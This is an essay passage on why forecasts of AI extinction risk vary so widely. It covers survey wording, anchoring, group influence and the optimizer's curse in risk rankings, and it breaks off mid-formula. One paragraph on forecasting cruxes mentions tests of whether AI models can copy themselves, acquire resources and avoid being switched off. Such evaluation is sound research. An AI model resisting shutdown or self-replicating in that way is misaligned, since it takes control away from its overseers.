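The percentage scale may have pushed the first answers up. Surveys often explain it without mentioning small probabilities. The instructions in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, explain what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, but describe anything under 50% only as more likely not to happen. A respondent who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance has to think of typing 0.0001 unprompted. People mostly see percentages in weather reports and election forecasts, where the numbers are rarely that small, while they hear "one in a million" in connection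 with lotteries.

People also generally perceive "5%" as less risky than the equivalent "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). So somebody who wants to convey "possible but very unlikely" might write 0.1% when asked for a percentage but 1 in a million when asked for odds, because "1 in 1,000" sounds alarming. This could explain part of the drop, but the research compares formats for the same number and gives no reason to expect a drop by a factor of 600,000.

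Separating the effect of the examples from the effect of the format would take more groups. One group could see the rare examples written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. If its answers fell to millionths, the examples would be responsible. Another group could answer in the "1 in X" format after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or a lifetime risk of dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If its answers fell that low, the format would be responsible. Readers of the tournament report proposed a test of this kind.

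Even that test would measure only what changes people's answers, not which answer is right. Both formats can express any probability, and both can mislead. But knowledge about the world can rule out some answers. If the risk stayed constant, a 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 would mean one extinction in more than a billion years. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and humans face an added risk from nuclear weapons. The lower answer for extinction from all causes therefore looks much too low. The figures for AI can't be checked this way, because no species has lived alongside superintelligence.

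### Whether experts are less affected

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it probably mattered less for the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had well-considered views about the risks and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities than the public.

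A critic replied that nobody had measured how much less the question format affects superforecasters and experts than the public. If the other format lowered superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, both groups could still be less affected than the public. But the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 would fall from 0.38% to 0.00038%, and the experts' from 3% to 0.0003%. The experts' median would then be slightly lower than the superforecasters' instead of eight times higher. These drops are hypothetical, but no published measurement rules them out.

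The tournament's answers partly support the employee. At least half of the superforecasters put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million or less, so they were willing to give tiny probabilities. The median expert gave 0.02% for the same date. Neither fact shows that their answers for 2100 would stay the same if the question format changed.

The same doubt applies to the best-known surveys of AI researchers, which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. Their median probability that AI leads to something like human extinction has always been at least 5%. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the project, answers the objection that "5%" might really mean something minuscule. She argues that someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that many researchers answered 10%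 or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way to write a tiny number.

These arguments address rounding well but are weaker against the possibility that people have no firm number in mind and construct one from the question. The college graduates' median was also 5%, and people from the same sample then wrote 1 in 15 million. Grace's better evidence is that researchers who have thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give similar or slightly higher probabilities than the rest. If thinking harder led people to the tiny numbers, these researchers should give lower ones. However, people who are worried about AI probably also think about it more, which could hide any lowering effect of that thought. Grace also points out that, as far as she knew in 2025, nobody had observed the six-order-of-magnitude effect again.

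Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, written with the institute, explains that people tend to treat a very unlikely event as impossible until somebody asks about it, and then to give it too much weight, so asking the question changes the estimate it is supposed to measure. The institute has planned studies to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true answer. Another idea is to ask only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. The college graduates' comparison between AI and all causes stayed steady, which is a reason to expect that people would do better at such comparisons.

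Vasco Grilo, a reader of Morris's post, raised a different problem with wording. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so 99.99994% of a population of eight billion would have to die. Grilo suspects that many forecasters were picturing the loss of 99% or 99.99%, which would leave 80 million or 800,000 survivors. He suggested asking about a series of increasingly severe losses, so that forecasters would have to decide how much less likely each one is than the last.

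### Anchors

Psychologists have studied several ways a question can shift an answer, and at least three matter here. One is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people have just seen. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune that was marked from 0 to 100 but rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

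The number on the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, yet it changed the median answer by a factor of 1.8. Respondents to the extinction survey had more reason to be influenced by its examples, since they may have taken them as a hint about what sort of answer made sense. The scale in the wheel experiment also ended at 100, which limited the wheel's influence. The X in "1 in X" has no upper limit, so an anchor on that scale can lower a probability estimate by any factor. Percentages can also act as an anchor, because someone who considers only whole numbers from 1 to 99 cannot go below 1 in 100.

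### "Fifty-fifty" as "I don't know"

Some people who write 50% do not mean that an event is as likely as not. In *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people gave this answer more often when they had to supply their own number than when they could mark a point on a printed scale, which suggests that many meant they had no idea.

A large 1997 survey of American teenagers shows how much this can distort a small probability. The survey asked for their chance of dying within the next year. The average answer was nearly 19%, although the true rate was below 0.1%, and many of the teenagers answered exactly 50%. The man who put the chance of a Yellowstone eruption at 5% made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

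Answering 50% to mean "I don't know" affects averages much more than medians. Suppose 80 out of 100 people put the probability of extinction at 0.1%, and the other 20 answer 50% for this reason. The average is about 10%, but the median is still 0.1%. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the averages for three versions of a question about extinction or similar disempowerment ranged from 14% to 19%, while the medians were 5% or 10%. Sincere pessimists must account for some of that difference, and nobody can tell from the answers alone how much comes from people who meant "I don't know". Asking everybody who answers 50% a follow-up question would help distinguish the two groups.

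### Spreading probability over the options

People also tend to divide probability evenly among the possibilities a question brings to mind. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 with two questions about the weather that mean the same thing. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median answer was about 30% for the first question and 15% for the second, compared with 50% and 14% for an even split.

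Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities. Fox and Robert Clemen proposed in 2005 that people start by splitting probability evenly among the options and then adjust too little for what they know. They found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. They also thought it partly explained the earlier result with the diagram of car faults, because people who saw fewer branches divided their probability between fewer options, whether or not they had forgotten the missing causes.

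Even a weak pull towards an even split can overwhelm a small probability. Suppose a person believes that extinction has a 0.1% chance, but their answer is a mixture of 90% belief and 10% even split. If the question has two possible answers, extinction or no extinction, they will say:

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%

If the question lists five outcomes, including extinction, an even split gives each one 20%, and the person will answer 2.09%. Their belief is the same in both cases, and both answers are more than 20 times as high as that belief.

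AI Impacts unintentionally ran a rough test of this. One question asked researchers to divide 100% between five long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Other questions asked directly for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, and the medians for the direct questions were 5% or 10%. A strong pull towards an even split should have made the direct answers much higher than the five-way ones. The test is weak because the questions describe different events and because 5% is a popular round number that people might choose in either case.

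### Dates that depend on the question

AI Impacts deliberately asks similar questions in several ways, and its surveys show that wording has large effects on predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. In the "fixed-probability" version, researchers name the year by which there is a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that an event will have happened. In the "fixed-years" version, they give the chance that it happens within a set number of years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) explains that the two versions sample different points on the same curve and are otherwise logically equivalent, but respondents treated them differently in every prediction question.

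Asking for the probability of a technology within a fixed number of years usually gives later dates than asking how many years it will take to reach a fixed probability. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of it within 40 years gave a median of 30%. If both groups had the same beliefs, the second answer should have been 50%. AI Impacts averages the two versions, which is a fair compromise as long as nobody knows which is more accurate.

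The description of the event matters far more. The survey defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions concern what is technically feasible, so resistance from customers or regulators should not delay either date. The researchers were also asked to assume that science continues without major disruption.

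| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that they can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for all occupations cannot be later than the date for all tasks. In the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, it was 69 years later. The definition of high-level machine intelligence leaves very little for a human worker to add, even if an occupation is more than a collection of tasks, as some people argue. A more likely explanation for the gap is that the questions make people think of different things. Before the question about all occupations, researchers estimated dates for particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named a job that they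 expected to be among the last to be automated, so they had a difficult case in mind when they answered.

Each date also depends partly on the analysis. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that each researcher supplies only three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts have to fit a continuous curve to each set of three and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. The fixed-years questions of 2016 covered no more than the next 50 years, so half of the evidence for a date around 2138 is extrapolated from answers about the period before 2066.

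These surveys are out of date as a record of what researchers expect. AI Impacts has published a newer one, from 2024, titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The effects of wording are still informative because they appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even as the predicted dates changed.

### Three versions of the extinction question

Wording had a much smaller effect when AI Impacts asked about extinction. In 2023 it randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

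| Cause in the question | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | none | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | none | 10% |
| Future AI advances | within 100 years | 5% |

Loss of control over AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but they were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. The deadline made no difference to the median. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than a century away, and if researchers agreed, their answers with and without the deadline should be close.

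AI Impacts concludes that the median of at least 5% is robust to changes in wording. This holds for the changes it tested, all of which kept the percentage scale. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that an earlier survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, which asked a similar but not identical question, found 2%. The 5% figure also includes bad outcomes other than extinction. Grace acknowledges that several researchers wrote about such outcomes in their comments, and that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the 5%.

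### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

Readers can also misunderstand a forecast when the question was clear to the people who answered it. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the first LEAP results, including forecasts about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. But the survey question, which Murphy and colleagues print in an appendix, asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress, not how likely each scenario was.

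The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) first criticised the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours, and there was no option for near-stagnation. The critic feared that this would anchor panelists on fast progress. A report co-author replied that the slow scenario would still be the "best matching" one if progress were even slower, and that some panelists thought it had already happened. AI agents now often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so that part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious. The worry about the missing option remains reasonable, since people might divide their answers differently among four scenarios than among three.

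The critic later objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean that he has a 55% chance of winning the election. The author defended the method on the ground that nobody can settle objectively which scenario came true, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes and reward accurate predictions. That is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer is still a predicted vote share. After further argument from titotal, the institute revised the report in December 2025 to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

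The size of the possible error depends on how much the panel will agree in 2030. Let p be a forecaster's probability that the rapid scenario is truly the best match. Let a be the share of the panel that would choose it in that case, and b the share that would choose it anyway if it were not. Then:

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

| Share choosing "rapid" if it is the best match (a) | Share choosing it if it is not (b) | Probability implied by an expected share of 23% |
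|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 20% | 7.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 40% |

The original report's reading is correct only in special cases, such as the top row, where every panelist recognises the right scenario. The panel was already far from that kind of agreement in 2025, when some members believed the slow scenario for 2030 had arrived.

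## Vivid scenarios, motives and group opinion

The XPT's participants all answered identically worded questions, so wording alone cannot explain why their estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. People on each side of the debate also offer psychological explanations for the other side's numbers, which involve three processes. A judgment shortcut is a quick way of estimating, such as calling an event likely because it is easy to imagine, and it can mislead even someone with no stake in the answer. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence by what one wants to be true. Social influence means moving towards other people's opinions, for example by adopting a number already in circulation.

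### Shortcuts

In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called availability. They played students lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Afterwards, 80 of the 99 students wrongly said the sex with the famous names was more numerous.

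titotal suggests that films about killer AI could raise estimates of AI risk in the same way. But nobody can recall a real case of extinction by AI, so forecasters have to imagine one, and a later experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is closer to their situation. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes it. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and only 0.14% for the suspension alone.

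The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations that they might not have thought of on their own. A detailed story about an AI that escapes from its developers could raise estimates of extinction in the same way, even though every added detail makes that story less likely. The effect can also lower an estimate, since someone who cannot picture how an AI would kill everybody may conclude that it couldn't.

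Another shortcut is to expect the future to resemble the present, which usually lowers estimates of AI's effects. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria studied a version of this by showing people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asking what it would be five years later. Growth at the same rate would take it to about 22,000. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

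The XPT contains a possible example. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the tournament's superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts in 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, earlier than either group expected. However, one question about mathematics is weak evidence about forecasts of extinction, and expecting little change is often a good way to forecast the next year or two.

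### Having a stake in the answer

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested motivated reasoning in 1995 using the papers from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had claimed about $100,000. Participants played either the motorcyclist or the driver being sued. Before negotiating, they predicted what a judge who had read the same papers would award, with a bonus for coming close. When participants learned their role before reading the papers, those playing the motorcyclist predicted about $18,500 more than those playing the driver, compared with about $7,000 more when they learned it afterward.

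All of the participants had a role by the time they made their predictions, so the larger difference must come mostly from how they read the papers. Someone who joins an AI safety group or an AI company before studying the arguments is in a similar position to the participants who knew their role from the start. The bias could raise or lower an estimate, depending on what the person hopes to find. It persisted even when participants were offered cash for accuracy, and people forecasting extinction by 2100 cannot collect such a reward.

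### Numbers in circulation

In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after hearing several others, secretly working for him, agree on a wrong answer. Participants went along with the wrong answer about 37% of the time, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. Forecasters of extinction can't check their answers by looking, so they have more reason to rely on other people's opinions.

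An exchange during the XPT shows how this can happen. According to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), one expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk from AI over the next century at about one in ten. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Karger remembers such arguments going back and forth without progress.

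titotal describes how a number might spread. A well-known thinker guesses 5% for some new danger, a few colleagues settle near 5%, and everyone else then treats 5% as the moderate view. Had the first guess been 0.1%, that might have become the moderate view instead. This is a thought experiment, but Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts observed something like it with music in 2006. They divided thousands of visitors to a website into separate groups, let them download any of 48 unknown songs, and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each one. One song came first in one group and 40th in another.

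People's estimates tend to move towards numbers they have heard, as they did towards the number on the wheel of fortune in the anchoring experiment. A widely repeated number could therefore raise the estimate of someone who would otherwise have said 0.01%, and lower the estimate of someone who would have said 80%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's 20% and Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% in support of a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. Geoffrey Hinton's and Elon Musk's estimates are close to these. All four people may have judged the evidence similarly, or they may have heard one another's numbers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) recounts Philip Tetlock's example of a president whose ten advisers all give an operation a 70% chance of success. If the advisers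 all worked from the same information, the president has learned no more from the ten of them than he could have learned from one.

### Four months of paid persuasion

The XPT was partly meant to test whether good arguments would lead people to agree. The organisers at first grouped superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and teammates' votes helped decide who received bonuses for persuasive arguments.

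| Median for extinction from AI by 2100 | Before discussion | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The difference between the medians fell from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but their ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. The superforecasters' median also fell, which moved it away from the experts' view. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he did not put much weight on the change, because news about AI during the tournament may have caused it. People dropping out could also have shifted the medians without anyone changing their mind.

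In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues also report that strong proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts, though not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of persuasion would be puzzling if participants had sifted the evidence methodically, as ideal Bayesians would, but is less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no outcome can soon embarrass them. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already named slow feedback on accuracy as a weakness of forecasting tournaments in this field.

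This explanation fits the findings, but so do others. A person who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should give ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. Karger notes that the beginning of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line. His team found that short-range forecasts hardly differed between the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried. The two groups could have had different models of the future that lead to similar near-term predictions.

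People also often overestimate how many others agree with them when they have no cause to defend. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed guessed that 62% of students would agree, and those who refused guessed that only 33% would. Worried forecasters may also have judged other participants by the people they know, who are probably more worried than average.

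Even ideal Bayesians can end up disagreeing if they start from different probabilities. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people must have identical estimates if they start from identical probabilities and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current estimates. The assumption of identical starting points is doubtful in practice. If one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both accept new evidence with a likelihood ratio of two, the first moves to 0.2% and the second to 40%. Both have responded correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points, and the ratio between their odds has not changed.

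Arguments could still bring the two sides' views closer if one side knew something the other did not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with the central ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning these ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. The XPT was not an ideal place to fill such gaps in knowledge. Several participants complained on a forum about slow comment threads, and one described teammates as about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames whose feedback often took more than a week. Another participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

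### Roots of disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and much closer contact between them. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and others familiar with AI, whom the organisers expected to give more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group ended at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

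Over the eight-week project, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including Google DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side in which they summarised each other's views and looked for the source of their disagreement. In a final survey, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. So ignorance of the arguments is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, though people can summarise an argument without understanding it deeply.

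The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed this to the growing response of governments and the public to AI, which had more to do with the recent release of GPT-4 than with the sceptics' arguments. Such small shifts also occur outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects reported that at least one side had shifted its beliefs, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

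Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. The crux that would most reduce disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

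A sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9% start about 23 percentage points apart. The concerned participant's estimate would rise to 30.5% if METR finds these abilities and fall to 19.4% if it doesn't, while the sceptic's would stay close to 0.2% either way. The gap would therefore widen to about 30 points after a positive finding and narrow to about 19 after a negative one. Both people think a negative finding is more likely, so on average the gap would shrink, but only by about one point, or 5%.

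One reason cruxes move sceptics so little on average is mathematical. A coherent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% can therefore assign at most a 10% chance to later being at 1% or higher. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% if METR found these abilities, but saw only a 1% chance that it would. Sceptics can therefore expect little change on average and still be willing to change their minds a great deal.

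Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median participant in each group said that neither faster US economic growth before 2030 nor a government requirement to test AI models before release would change their estimate. The groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100.

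The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed much more about what happens next and how fast. The median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap, because the median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100 was still 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics.

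Over a thousand years, the estimates were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI will cause extinction, a halving of the population or a severe fall in human well-being. This list is broader than existential catastrophe, so the longer period isn't the only reason the estimates were closer. The near-agreement still fits a difference in outlook that Rosenberg and colleagues describe. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrives, less intelligent ones have often gone extinct as a result.

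The sceptics' assumption could be a mental shortcut, in which people expect the present to continue, or a sound lesson from history. The project can't show which, because people with the two outlooks make similar predictions about most of what could be observed by 2030.

### The motives each side alleges

People on each side have also suggested motives for the other's estimates.

| Alleged motive | How it might work | Effect on the estimate |
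|---|---|---|
| Feeling that one's work matters | A safety researcher would rather be saving humanity than fixing software | Higher |
| Group loyalty | A low number could disappoint worried friends and colleagues | Higher |
| Publicity | Alarming numbers attract readers and donors, and make a company's product sound powerful | Higher |
| Comfort | It is distressing to believe that everyone may soon die | Lower |
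| Professional pride | AI researchers do not want their life's work to be a danger, and superforecasters do not want to look gullible | Lower |
| Financial interest | Employees and investors would lose money if governments restricted AI | Lower |

Most of these allegations about motives are only suggestions. titotal raises two, the wish to be saving humanity and the avoidance of distressing information, but offers no data on either. The available evidence is indirect, and some of it counts against the allegations.

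The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If safety researchers exaggerated only the danger they work on, their estimates for other dangers should be ordinary. This pattern therefore seems to reflect a general belief that civilisation is fragile, or a habit of using larger numbers, more than pride in one field. It doesn't rule out a motive shared by everyone who works on existential risk.

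Group loyalty has the best evidence, though it is ambiguous. In the 2023 project, the 2030 question that mattered most to the concerned group was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates. If they did, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, and if not it would be about 32%. The sceptics' median would be 0.1% either way. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would change their views, which would raise the sceptics' median to 1%. Each side would follow its own authorities, but Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to reflect trust than conformity, because when people whose judgment one respects change their minds, it suggests that they have learned something important.

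The sceptics' answers don't fit the idea that they simply wanted comfort. They gave a 30% chance of a terrible outcome within a thousand years, and one of them called even a 1% risk high. But a disaster centuries away is easier to live with, so the wish for comfort might still have affected their estimates for this century. Rodriguez and Harris's interview also mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a journalist that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. Although she wanted to give a low number, hers was five times the XPT experts' median.

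The heads of AI companies have a financial reason to give low estimates of the danger, but Amodei and Musk give high ones. Critics may say that talk of danger advertises the companies' products, but an estimate can't be evidence of greed if the opposite estimate would have counted as evidence too.

### From motive to error

A person's motives can explain why they might be wrong without showing that they are. Holding on to a belief despite counterarguments does not prove motivated reasoning either. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes experiments in which conversations with an AI that answered conspiracy believers' particular reasons durably reduced their beliefs, although many people have assumed that such believers ignore evidence because they want the theories to be true.

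A person's motive affects how much weight their opinion deserves as evidence. Suppose an impartial expert has an 80% chance of calling the risk high if it is high, and a 20% chance if it is not. The expert's warning then has a likelihood ratio of four, and would raise a listener's probability that the risk is high from 10% to about 31%. For an expert with a stake in alarming people, those chances might be 90% and 60%. The ratio is then only 1.5, and the listener should go from 10% to about 14%. If the expert would give the warning whether or not the risk was high, the ratio is one and the listener should stay at 10% rather than go lower. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from someone who would lose money if people took the risk seriously.

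This calculation applies to opinions that a listener has to take on trust. If the expert also gives an argument, the listener can check its premises and logic, whose soundness doesn't depend on who makes the argument. In the lawsuit experiment, knowing that someone had played the motorcyclist was a reason to suspect that their prediction was too high, but finding out whether it was required comparing it with the judge's award.

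## How selection distorts the estimates people hear

The estimates that reach the public can be misleading as a set even if every forecaster is unbiased and has no stake in the answer. People mostly hear about the dangers that someone ranked highest, and they hear about them from specialists who chose to study them, agreed to state a probability, and caught a journalist's attention. Each of these filters can favor high estimates or low ones.

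### The optimizer's curse

In 1969 oil companies bid for drilling leases on Alaska's North Slope. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to $370 million. The companies bidding for a lease were all guessing the value of the same oil, and the highest of many honest guesses is likely to be too high. Economists call this the winner's curse. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

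Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the best. The wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. Figures in Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper show that the overestimate shrinks as the gaps between the true values grow. The gaps and overestimates below are in standard deviations of the error.

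| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that if all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but it is a mistake to believe that the option is as good as its estimate suggests.

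If some estimates are noisier than others, a ranking of them is unreliable. Of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania, six were among the smallest 3% of schools, about four times their proportional share. Luck affects a small school's average score more than a large school's, so small schools tend to be overrepresented at both ends of a ranking.

### A simulation of threats to humanity

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, applied the curse to human extinction. The post simulates a researcher who estimates the chance that each of 100 threats will wipe out humanity, and then ranks them.

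The simulation first draws each threat's true risk from a power law. The lowest possible risk is one in ten million, and risks ten times larger are ten times rarer. titotal chose a power law because the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, but admits that the argument is weak because each of those patterns covers only one kind of danger.

The simulation then multiplies each true risk by a random error, so each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. About 68% of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. In one run, the top threat appeared to have a 6.64% chance of causing extinction, but its true risk was 0.00002%, or one in five million. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold. (Other passages in the post put it at 50,000 or 100,000.) The top threat typically appeared to be a 1% risk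 when its true risk was about one in a million.

The factor is so large because the errors vary far more than the true risks. Half of the threats have a true risk at most twice the minimum, and nine tenths have one at most ten times the minimum. But the largest of 100 errors is typically an overestimate by a factor of about 100,000, so the researcher's ranking of the threats depends mostly on the errors.

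titotal also varied the assumptions.

| Change to the simulation | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats | about 1 million times |
| Errors larger by one order of magnitude | about 100 times the previous figure |
| All threats underestimated 1,000-fold on average | still around ten times or more |
| More widely spread true risks and smaller errors (1.5 orders of magnitude) | over 100 times |
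| 1,000 threats, more tightly bunched true risks, and larger errors (3 orders of magnitude) | about 1 trillion times |

When titotal made the true risks more alike but changed no other input, the result hardly changed. Setting all the inputs to optimistic values at once could turn the overestimate into an underestimate. The simulation also leaves out correlations between estimates, which titotal thinks would probably weaken the curse.

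In another version, estimates for 50 well-understood threats were typically off by one order of magnitude, and estimates for 50 "speculative" threats by two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, but was actually a quarter as dangerous. titotal compares this with Toby Ord's estimates, which put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. If Ord thought his AI figure was much less certain than his nuclear figure, he could consistently conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger.

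### Shrinking an estimate toward a prior

The standard remedy is to move each estimate towards what a person would have believed before making it, and to move noisy estimates further. For risks that differ by orders of magnitude, the calculation uses base-10 logarithms:

corrected estimate = prior mean + [t²/(t² + s²)] × (estimate − prior mean)

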